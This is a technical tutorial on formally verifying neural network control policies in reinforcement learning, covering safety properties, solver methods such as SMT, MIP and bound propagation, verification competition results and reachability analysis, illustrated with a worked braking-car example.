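# Formal verification of neural network control policies in reinforcement learning

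## Policies, environments and what a safety proof claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Engineers have trained such networks to play Go and video games, move robot hands and drive cars, and in some of these uses one bad choice in a million matters. Formal verification means proving that a statement about a system holds in every case the statement covers, whereas testing checks only the cases somebody ran. For a trained agent, the statement of most interest is that it never causes a state its designers have ruled out, such as a collision.

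### The environment and the policy

The usual mathematical model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the agent receives a numerical reward R(s, a). The transition function P describes the environment's dynamics. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. As Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) point out in their tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this assumption means the modeller doesn't have to keep track of history. A deterministic environment is the special case in which one successor state has probability 1.

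A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a small MDP, a table could hold the value of every action in every state. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states (Landers and Doryab, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*), and most robots have a continuous range of states, so a neural network replaces the table. A deep Q-network, for example, takes the state as input and outputs an estimate of the return that follows each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. After training, the weights are fixed, so the policy is an ordinary mathematical function that is very large but whose weights can all be inspected.

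The agent often receives only an observation of the state. A partially observable MDP adds a set of observations and the probability that each state produces each one. In an Atari console game, the state is the console's memory, registers and timers, while the agent receives only the screen image. A single observation can lack important information. For example, a distance sensor measures the gap to an obstacle but not the speed of approach, which takes two successive readings. Good policies under partial observation therefore often need memory, so their actions depend on the history as well as the current input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists policies with memory among the field's open challenges.

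### Why a high average is no guarantee

Expected return is an average over traces, where a trace is one complete run of states and actions. Suppose a delivery robot scores 100 points for a normal trip and −1,000 for a trip that ends in a collision. A policy that collides once in 10,000 trips averages 99.89 points. A more cautious policy that never collides but takes slightly longer might average 99.80, so maximising expected return selects the policy that collides. A larger penalty can reverse this choice, but for any finite penalty, a policy that collides rarely enough can still have the higher expected return.

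Constrained reinforcement learning assigns a cost to each unsafe event and requires the expected total cost to stay below a limit. Goodall and colleagues object that such constraints "control an expectation, not every trajectory". Discounting also lets a policy lower its total cost by postponing violations. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004 in the sum. *R2L* (2025) instead maximises the probability that the return reaches a chosen threshold. This is closer to what an engineer wants, but the highest achievable probability may still be below 1.

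Ordinary evaluation does not show that a policy is safe either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may look robust only because its developers tested it on the training scenario, and that a training curve can rise while performance on the real task gets worse. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers rank agents by average score, whereas safety-critical uses require worst-case guarantees. The high-scoring agents examined in the paper broke many simple safety rules.

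### A braking car

A system small enough for pencil and paper makes the difference between a good run and a proof concrete. A car approaches an obstacle. Its state is the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Each second the state changes as follows:

- new distance = d − v
- new speed = v − u, where u = max(0, v − d/4)

A neural network with a single neuron outputs the braking u. The neuron multiplies d by −1/4 and v by 1, adds the results and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The car brakes whenever its speed exceeds a quarter of its distance, and braking reduces its speed by exactly the excess. The policy and the car form a closed loop because braking changes the speed, the speed changes the distance, and both are the network's next input. The car starts anywhere between 40 and 44 m from the obstacle,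 at any speed between 10 and 11 m/s. A collision is any state with d at or below 0.

Here is the trace from the nearest and fastest start:

| Second | Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Braking u (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | 29 | 10 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 19 | 7.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 11.75 | 4.75 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.94 | 1.19 |

There is no collision in these four seconds. But the table covers only one of infinitely many starting states, and the car is still moving at the end of it.

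Showing that the car is safe from the nearest, fastest start does not mean it is safe from all the others, because the network may brake later when the car starts farther away. From 44 m at 11 m/s, a quarter of the distance equals the speed, so the car does not brake in the first second. It is then at 33 m and 11 m/s, against 29 m and 10 m/s on the trace above, which makes it 4 m farther away but 1 m/s faster. Deciding which state is more dangerous takes an argument, and with thousands of neurons instead of one, nobody could find that argument by inspection. The research project UnCoVerCPS, on the control and verification of systems that join software to physical machinery, notes that a single bad trajectory proves a system unsafe, but failing to find one does not prove it safe, because infinitely many trajectories remain.

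### Safety properties, reachable sets and verdicts

"The car never hits the obstacle" is a safety property. Goodall and colleagues define a safety property as one where every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The car eventually comes within 2 m of the obstacle" is a liveness property, and no finite run can refute it, because the car might still get there later.

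The simplest safety property is that no trace enters a given set of unsafe states. Requirements that depend on earlier states can be put in the same form. For example, "after a warning light, brake in the next second" concerns two consecutive states. A small automaton can run alongside the environment and record whether the light was on. The requirement then becomes that the automaton never enters its failure state.

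The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from the given initial states. If it contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe in that environment. Computing the set exactly usually takes too long, because verifying a neural network is NP-complete and the running time of every known exact algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore often compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

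In the car example, the extra states come from bounding distance and speed separately. After one second the car's distance is between 29 and 34 m and its speed is between 10 and 11 m/s. The rectangle with these sides contains the state (29, 11), which the car cannot reach, because it gets to 29 m only by starting at 40 m and 11 m/s, and from there the network slows it to 10 m/s. Such extra states do not matter if the whole over-approximation avoids the unsafe set. If the two sets overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that never occur.

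A verifier is sound if its verdict "safe" is always right, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Papers classify false alarms differently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts a false report of a violation against completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts it against soundness. For computed sets, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) defines a sound set as one that includes every reachable output and a complete set as one that includes no unreachable output. By these definitions, an over-approximation is sound but not complete.

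*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) presents DeepNNC, a verifier for closed-loop systems. A user can interrupt its computation at any time and still obtain a set that contains the true reachable set, so a "safe" verdict is sound at every stage. The method is complete only when the computation converges and the overestimation error goes to zero.

### One decision, a closed loop, a real car

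The phrase "a verified policy" can cover claims of very different scope. Many proofs concern a single decision of the network. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, they show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the car, one such claim is that the network brakes by at most 1 m/s at every permitted start, which is true because v − d/4 is at most 11 − 10 = 1. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, the network controlling a robot with laser range sensors must never choose "forward" when an obstacle lies straight ahead, for any sensor noise up to a fixed size.

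Because such a statement leaves out the environment, it is comparatively easy to check but does not rule out a collision. A policy can withstand noise at every step and still fail, because small errors add up over a long run.

A claim about the closed loop covers the interaction, meaning that for every start s₀ in the starting set and every time t, the state sₜ is not unsafe. Landers and Doryab explain that checking t consecutive decisions of a network with n nodes is like checking one network with t·n nodes, so the worst-case effort rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. The car's neuron has two cases, braking and not braking, so ten seconds allow 1,024 combinations, although many may never occur.

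Even a complete proof about the closed loop applies only to a model of the system. A real car may have worn brakes or drive on wet roads, and its computer may not reproduce the network exactly as the verifier analysed it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network from its deployments and describes a deployment environment in which the network's classifications flip. A claim about the deployed system therefore needs both the proof and evidence that the model matches the system. Marzari and colleagues observe that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, and leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, the closed loop or a set of possible environments.

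### How long, and with what probability

A closed-loop claim also needs a time span. "No collision within four seconds" is a bounded claim, and "no collision ever" is an unbounded one. On the same trace, the distance falls to 4.06, then 2.31, then 1.30 m, and the car is still creeping forward after seven seconds. Each second added to the table confirms another bounded claim but leaves the unbounded one undecided.

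In a random environment, the claim that a policy never reaches an unsafe state may be false for every useful policy. A weaker claim is that the probability of reaching one is at most some number p. Goodall and colleagues require the safety property to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance. They call the case ε = 0 hard, or almost-sure, safety. In an MDP with finitely many states, this is equivalent to never reaching an unsafe state, because every possible finite run has positive probability. With continuous noise the two can differ, because an unsafe trace may be possible and yet have probability zero.

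A probability of failure means little without a time span. If a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of colliding in each second, independently of earlier seconds, the chance of a collision is about 30 per cent over an hour and 100 per cent over unlimited time.

### Equations or a simulator

The form in which the environment is available strongly affects what a verifier can prove about the closed loop. A symbolic model consists of equations or logical formulas, which the verifier can apply to whole sets of states at once. For example, one line of arithmetic with the equation "new distance = d − v" gives the range of new distances for all permitted starts, 29 to 34 m.

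A black-box simulator is a program that the user can run but not inspect. The user resets it to a starting state and gives it an action, and it returns the next state or observation. From the start (40, 11), a simulator of the car would return (29, 10), but that output gives no information about a start at 40.1 m. Even after a million calls, any untested state between the tested ones could lead to a collision, unless further information about those states rules it out.

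Some simulators can also save and restore their state, which lets a verifier try every action from the same state. Otherwise, the verifier must replay the episode from the reset for each alternative, and the replay reaches the same state only if the environment repeats itself exactly.

Reinforcement learning needs only an environment that can be reset and stepped, so engineers can train a policy even when nobody has the environment's equations. Landers and Doryab count this among its advantages over traditional control methods, which require a well-specified model. However, verification by constraint solving or abstract interpretation (running a program on sets of values instead of single ones) requires a symbolic form of both the network and the environment. Atari games do not provide a symbolic form of the environment, because their mechanics are inside an emulator.

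The term "black box" is also used for the autonomous system under test, including its network, as in Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*. Treating that system as closed improves scalability but gives up formal guarantees. Less is hidden when verifying a trained policy against a simulator, because the environment is closed but the network's weights are all available. Those weights are enough to verify a claim about a single decision.

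## Proving properties of the network alone

A property of a single decision involves only the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs. From here on, Y contains the forbidden outputs, because most solvers search for failures. The property holds if no input x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. An input in X that does give such an output is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once.

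X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Y is usually a list of linear inequalities. For the robot that must not drive forward into an obstacle, suppose the network outputs y₀ for "forward", y₁ for "left" and y₂ for "right", and the policy picks the action with the largest output. The solver must then find a sensor reading in X for which y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂, or prove that none exists.

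### Exact methods

A ReLU network alternates linear layers with ReLUs. Fixing the sign of every neuron's input reduces the network to one linear function, and linear programming can then quickly check whether a property holds. Exact solvers search through the possible combinations of signs.

One family of methods uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. For a neuron with input z and output y, either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z ≥ 0 and y = z. The solver picks a case for one neuron after another and backtracks when the linear constraints contradict each other. A contradiction after three choices rules out every combination that includes those choices, so the search can finish long before trying all 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons.

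Mixed-integer programming (MIP) turns the choice into a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ h·δ
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

The constraints force y = z when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi can then search for a counterexample. A neuron whose input cannot change sign within X needs no δ, so computing tight bounds l and h beforehand can reduce the number of δ variables.

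Both families still have an exponential worst case, and a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid it. Because verification is NP-hard, a fast method for all networks would also give a fast method for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One such problem is deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A formula can be turned into a network by making each variable an input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 excludes the values in between. An input that makes all these terms 0 is a satisfying assignment.

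*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on this idea. It consists of 100 formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not, and the correct verdict for each is known in advance, so the benchmark can expose bugs in verifiers. Trained networks are often easier to verify than these encoded formulas, because many of their neurons keep the same sign throughout X.

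### Bounding the output

A verifier can compute bounds on the network's output instead of separating the cases. Interval bound propagation does this by passing a range of values through the network layer by layer. For example, a network with two neurons can compute the absolute value of its input as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x is between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the interval method gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never positive at the same time, but the method treats their outputs as independent even though both depend on x.

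Linear bound propagation preserves that connection. If a neuron's input z ranges from l < 0 to h > 0, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

With l = −1 and h = 1, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (−x + 1)/2 for the second. The x terms cancel in their sum, giving an upper bound of 1, which is exact. The lower bound depends on the slopes. With α = 1 for the first neuron and α = 0 for the second, the lower line is x, which falls to −1. With equal slopes, the lower line is 0, which is also exact. In larger networks the best slopes are not obvious, so some verifiers adjust them by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving.

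*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this for a deep network. To prove that the network always scores "left" above "forward", the verifier needs a lower bound on y₁ − y₀. It works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last layer by its lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative, then substitutes the formula for the previous layer. It repeats this until it has a linear function of the inputs that lies below y₁ − y₀ everywhere in X. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner and takes one line of arithmetic to find. If that minimum is above 0, the property holds. The whole pass takes about as much computation as a gradient during training, although the verifier also needs l and h for each neuron, which it can get by applying the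 same procedure to the layers before it.

### Branch and bound

If the bound is too loose to decide the property, the verifier can split X into smaller boxes and bound the output on each one. For |x|, splitting at 0 gives the intervals from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. On each interval, one neuron is always off and the other passes its input through unchanged, so plain intervals give the exact range, 0 to 1. The verifier discards every box on which the bound proves the property and splits the others again. It can also split on the sign of a neuron's input instead of splitting X. This is the same case analysis that the exact methods use, but with a quick bound to prune each case.

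The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines these steps. It begins with a gradient-based search for a counterexample, which quickly disproves many false properties. If the search finds nothing, it computes linear bounds once for all of X, and it starts splitting only if these are inconclusive. One splitting rule multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the range of the input with the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues, who belong to the group that develops the tool, consider this its main advantage over SMT and MIP solvers, which make little use of such hardware. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially, and the verifier returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

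### What such a proof means for the car

For the braking car, the network is u = ReLU(v − d/4), where d is distance, v is speed and u is braking. We might require the car to brake hard when it is close and fast, say u ≥ 5 whenever d ≤ 20 and v ≥ 10. In this region v − d/4 is at least 10 − 20/4 = 5, so the neuron is on and outputs at least 5.

The property therefore holds, but it does not determine whether the car collides. At 20 m and 10 m/s, the network slows the car by 5 m/s, which satisfies the property. The car is then at 10 m and 5 m/s, and from there its distance and speed both halve every second, so it never reaches the obstacle. At 8 m and 10 m/s, the network slows the car by 8 m/s, more than the property requires, but the car covers 10 m in that second and hits the obstacle.

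The proof also covers states that never occur. A car that starts 40 to 44 m away at 10 to 11 m/s is at least 29 m away after one second. After two seconds its speed is at most 8.5 m/s, and it never speeds up again. It is therefore never within 20 m at 10 m/s or more, so the verified requirement never applies. This conclusion depends on the equations of motion, which the proof about the network did not use.

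### ACAS Xu, from days to two minutes

The best-known test case for single-decision verification is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had precomputed a table of manoeuvres that was too large for the aircraft's computer, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It has five outputs, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output.

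In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver designed for ReLU networks, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. They proved, for instance, that one network's advisory is always "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The proof covers a continuous range of situations, which no number of simulated encounters could do. But according to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks did not finish.

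The same properties are now a standard benchmark. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools, alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

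These results depend heavily on splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Splitting works well on ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs, so a modest number of cuts makes the boxes small in every direction. The benchmark is close to solved, but its networks are of a size that favours splitting. The proofs also cover only the advisories, and showing that two aircraft that follow them stay apart requires analysing the closed loop.

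### How far to trust the solvers

Results are more mixed outside ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN won in 2026 and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94 per cent. Its developers had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in that track, though ACAS Xu was not one of the seven.

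The winner did worse than its average on a set of 60 image-classifier problems chosen to include difficult ones, solving 38. This matters for policies that take camera or screen images as input, because an image gives the network thousands of inputs and splitting them one at a time makes little progress. The networks in this set had also been trained to be easy to verify, and most policies are not trained that way.

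A sound algorithm can also have an unsound implementation. The organisers recorded 58 wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples for the tool nnenum on the main track, and one for alpha-beta-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second overall, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Its record is encouraging but limited evidence that its implementation is sound, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, the first must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. If every tool wrongly reports a proof, nobody notices the error. One benchmark therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers would eventually like every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

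Rounding can also make an input count as a violation in one calculation but not in another when its output is very close to the boundary of Y. The 2026 rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the forbidden set by up to 0.0001, but the organisers do not use such a counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on policies for several tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and bringing an aircraft back into formation (Dubins rejoin). All the policies were fully connected ReLU networks that chose from a fixed list of actions, and the verifiers checked whether sensor noise could change the chosen action. Many of the verifiers took similar times on an ACAS Xu property, but their performance differed more on these tasks. As the number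 of problems grew, the verifiers based on bound propagation outperformed the exact solvers, with alpha-beta-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl showing the most promising scaling.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, analysed agents designed for practical use. One of them, Pensieve, chooses one of six quality levels for the next few seconds of a streamed video. Earlier studies had checked its behaviour near individual inputs selected by an expert. Zangooei and colleagues wanted statements about the whole operating range, such as "if the measured network speed rises slightly, the video quality does not drop by three levels or more".

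This property compares two decisions, so they put two copies of the network side by side, one with input x and the other with x plus a small change s. A solver cannot easily handle the level the policy picks when that level varies across X, so they checked each forbidden pair of levels separately. With six levels, there are six pairs in which the quality drops by at least three. The property holds if and only if no input produces any of these pairs.

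With ten minutes per question, the solvers settled most questions when each input could vary over the middle 60 to 80 per cent of its range. Over the full range, many more ended in "unknown". A version of Pensieve with 27,142 parameters earned almost the same reward in training as one with 103,174, but the solvers left about 45 per cent fewer questions unresolved for the smaller version. An engineer who intends to verify a policy therefore has good reason to train the smallest network that performs well enough. Some properties that held at one stage of training failed at a later one, so more training did not reliably help.

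No single solver was best. Two solvers could handle the larger Pensieve network, and about 60 per cent of the questions they settled were settled by only one of them. A second agent, CMARS, divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. For its smallest versions, only MIP settled every question.

One version of CMARS can allocate up to 30 units of capacity. For this version, MIP proved robustness to small input changes in 208 of 210 queries and found counterexamples in the other two, so the property as a whole is false. In one counterexample, a change of 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29. The network was almost idle at the time, so testing under heavy load would have missed this case.

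### Finding all the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but not how often or where else. Engineers would prefer to have the complete set of inputs in X whose outputs lie in Y, so that they can retrain the policy or decide when a backup controller should take over. An exact method can compute this set as a collection of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and then measure their volume.

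Enumerating every region exactly is harder than finding one counterexample, and Marzari and colleagues describe it as #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy a logical formula, while the corresponding NP problem asks only whether one exists. Even a solver that answered every yes-or-no question instantly could still have an enormous number of separate regions to list.

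Approximate methods run faster but miss part of the set. PREMAP uses linear bounds, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also use random sampling and give probabilistic guarantees. The survey reports the following running times and shares of the unsafe region found. VCAS is a network for avoiding collisions by climbing or descending.

| Task | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
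| CartPole | – | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | – | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | – | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

On VCAS, the exact method took an hour and three quarters, while the approximate ones found about 90 per cent of the region in under 13 seconds. The time saved easily justifies the lower coverage when collecting new training data, but not in a safety proof. The missing tenth consists of unsafe inputs, and a backup controller that relied on the map would stay inactive there. On the other three tasks, the share found was as low as 75 per cent, and the survey gives no exact result for comparison.

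### Architectures that remain hard

Almost all of these results concern networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, also multiplies computed values together and applies the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions. The linear bounds that verifiers can put around a product are loose. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the standard bounds allow xy to be anything from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where its true value is 0. Splitting narrows this gap but does not close it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after a single split.

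Alpha-beta-CROWN supports these operations, so it can handle small transformers. The two in the VNN-COMP benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. Marzari and colleagues still list transformer policies as an open problem, partly because they read a history of variable length rather than a fixed set of inputs.

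Recurrent policies raise a different difficulty because their actions also depend on a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has observed so far. A verifier can unroll the network for a fixed number of steps and treat the result as one larger network, but this covers only histories of that length. Alternatively, it can let each number in the hidden state take any value within a fixed range. These ranges will usually include states that no real history produces, and a counterexample that starts from one of them may be a false alarm. The network's weights alone do not determine which hidden states can occur, because that also depends on what the policy observes, and therefore on how the environment responds to its earlier actions.

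## Computing every reachable state when the equations are known

With the environment's equations, a verifier can work out which states the policy will meet. Forward reachability does this one step at a time, for a whole set of states at once:

1. Enclose all possible present states in a set, such as a box.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose on that set, using bound propagation.
3. Apply the equations to the states and actions to get a set that contains every possible next state.
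4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe set. If it does not, go back to step 1 with the new set.

The user must supply the equations, a bounded starting set and a horizon, which is the number of steps to cover. If the equations include a disturbance such as wind, the user must also give its limits, and step 3 allows for every value within them. In continuous time, the state keeps changing between decisions, so the tool has to enclose the motion during the whole interval as well as the state at its end.

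If no computed set overlaps the unsafe set, the policy is safe from every permitted starting state up to the horizon. An overlap is inconclusive because each computed set is an over-approximation. Proving the system unsafe requires a permitted starting state whose trace ends in an unsafe state, so many tools run random simulations first. One of them, CORA, then encloses any failing run in a computed set, because ordinary simulations contain numerical errors.

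### Intervals and the braking car

The braking car is an example of how false alarms arise. At each step, its distance d from the obstacle becomes d − v and its speed v becomes v − u, where the network sets the braking u = max(0, v − d/4). The car starts 40 to 44 m from the obstacle at 10 to 11 m/s.

In the first second the car covers 10 to 11 m, so its distance is then 29 to 34 m. v − d/4 is between 10 − 11 = −1 and 11 − 10 = 1, so u is between 0 and 1. Subtracting this range from the range of v gives a new speed of 9 to 11 m/s. The second column of the table continues in this way.

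| Second | Distance, bounding v and u separately (m) | Distance, with new speed = min(v, d/4) (m) | True range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 to 34 | 29 to 34 | 29 to 34 |
| 2 | 18 to 25 | 18 to 24 | 19 to 24 |
| 3 | 7.5 to 19.75 | 9.5 to 16.75 | 11.75 to 15.5 |
| 4 | −3 to 20.5 | 3.5 to 12.25 | 7 to 9.5 |
| 5 | | −0.69 to 9.88 | 4.06 to 5.63 |

At second 4 the computed distance extends to −3 m, which would mean a collision. This is a false alarm, because the car is actually at least 7 m away. The error comes from treating v and u as independent. After two seconds the method computes a speed of 5.25 to 10.5 m/s and a braking of 0 to 6 m/s, so it allows for a car that travels at 10.5 m/s and does not brake. At that speed and at most 25 m from the obstacle, the network would brake by at least 4.25 m/s. The method also pairs the slowest car with the strongest braking, which gives a speed of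 −0.75 m/s, meaning the car drives backwards.

Rewriting the formula removes this error. The new speed v − max(0, v − d/4) equals min(v, d/4), in which v appears only once. This delays the false alarm until second 5 but does not prevent it, because the method still bounds distance and speed separately and so combines the nearest position with the highest speed, which never occur together.

The range of distances ends up wider than it began in both computed columns, while the true range shrinks from 5 m at second 1 to about 1.6 m at second 5. Every step starts from a set that already contains impossible states, computes where they would lead, and adds more impossible states, so a method that is accurate over one step can be useless over fifty.

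Boxes cause a related error when the dynamics rotate the set. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If the set keeps turning and the tool draws a new box at every step, this wrapping error multiplies.

### Keeping related values together

Symbolic unrolling treats several steps as one function instead of drawing a new box after each. The bounds from the min formula show that v − d/4 is positive after seconds 1, 2 and 3, so the network brakes each time and the new speed is d/4. If d and v now stand for the distance and speed after one second, repeated substitution gives a distance of (5/16)d − v/2 after five seconds. With d from 29 to 34 and v from 10 to 11, that distance is between 3.56 and 5.63 m. The alarm disappears, and the bounds are close to the true range. In a larger system the verifier usually cannot get an exact formula, but it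 can carry linear bounds through all the steps in the same way.

Other tools use sets that can represent dependencies between variables. A zonotope writes each variable in terms of shared coefficients. The car starts at d = 42 + 2a and v = 10.5 + 0.5b, where a and b range from −1 to 1. After one second, d = 31.5 + 2a − 0.5b. Because b also appears in the formula for speed, the set preserves the link between higher speed and shorter distance. A polynomial zonotope, which CORA uses, also allows products and powers of the coefficients, so it can represent the curved sets that nonlinear dynamics produce. The number of terms tends to grow with each step, and merging the small ones saves time but reintroduces some error.

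Taylor models express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For angles up to 0.5 radians, for instance, sin x is within 0.0003 of x − x³/6. The polynomial preserves the dependencies, but the error interval loses them and can grow from step to step. The tools CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the dynamics.

A single mixed-integer program can encode the network and the dynamics over the entire horizon. This represents the ReLUs exactly, so the only error comes from the piecewise-linear bounds on the nonlinear dynamics. But a network with 100 ReLUs that could be either active or inactive at each step needs 2,000 binary variables to cover 20 steps, plus those for the dynamics.

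All of these methods can be combined with splitting. If we divide the car's starting set into four equal rectangles and apply the min formula to each, the lowest distance at second 5 rises from −0.69 to 1.69 m. The false alarm returns at second 6, so a longer horizon needs more pieces. Halving every side of the box gives four pieces for the car but 4,096 for a system with 12 state variables, so tools try to split only the variables that matter most.

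### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes the states that lead into it. The car hits the obstacle within one second if v ≥ d. Otherwise its next state has distance d − v and speed min(v, d/4), and it hits the obstacle in the next second if min(v, d/4) ≥ d − v. A collision therefore occurs within two seconds exactly when v ≥ 3d/4. The same calculation gives v ≥ 2d/3 for three seconds and v ≥ 5d/8 for four. The nearest and fastest permitted start has v = 0.275d, so no permitted start leads to a collision within four seconds.

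Disturbances can give one state several successors, so Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish states that may enter a set from states that must enter it whatever the disturbance. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, backward analysis has to include every state that may lead there. It can use an over-approximation, because extra states don't make the proof unsound. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it needs an under-approximation of the states that must lead there, which leaves out any doubtful ones.

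Going backwards through a network is harder than going forwards because many inputs produce the same output. If a ReLU outputs 0, its input could have been any negative number. The states in which a policy picks a given action may also form many separate regions. Most earlier work on backward analysis with neural controllers assumed linear dynamics. FaBRIC, an algorithm from Akinwande and Katz's team, also handles nonlinear dynamics.

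FaBRIC combines the two directions. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains the basic idea, which is to divide the horizon into F forward and B backward steps and check that the forward set from the start does not meet the backward set from the unsafe states. Each set covers only part of the horizon, so it accumulates less error. For the car, three forward seconds with the min formula give a distance of at least 9.5 m and a speed of at most 6 m/s. To collide within two more seconds, a car 9.5 m away would need a speed of at least 7.1 m/s, and a car farther away would need more. The combination therefore proves that there is no collision by second 5, where the forward method alone raised a false alarm.

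### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also works backwards, but it computes a number for every state instead of the outline of a set. The user chooses a function l(x) that is positive for safe states and zero or negative for unsafe ones, such as the car's distance to the obstacle. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the system reaches between time t and the horizon T if it starts in state x and the disturbances are as bad as possible. If V is positive, the state is safe for that period. For a car 40 m from the obstacle and moving at 11 m/s, V is 4.06 m five seconds before T.

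When time advances in steps, the value with k steps left is the smaller of l(x) and the value of the next state with k − 1 steps left. In continuous time, this rule becomes a differential equation:

min{∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

The Hamiltonian H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves under the worst disturbance. The method usually also searches for the best possible control, so it finds the states from which no controller could avoid a failure. Verifying an existing policy requires using the network's output as the control instead.

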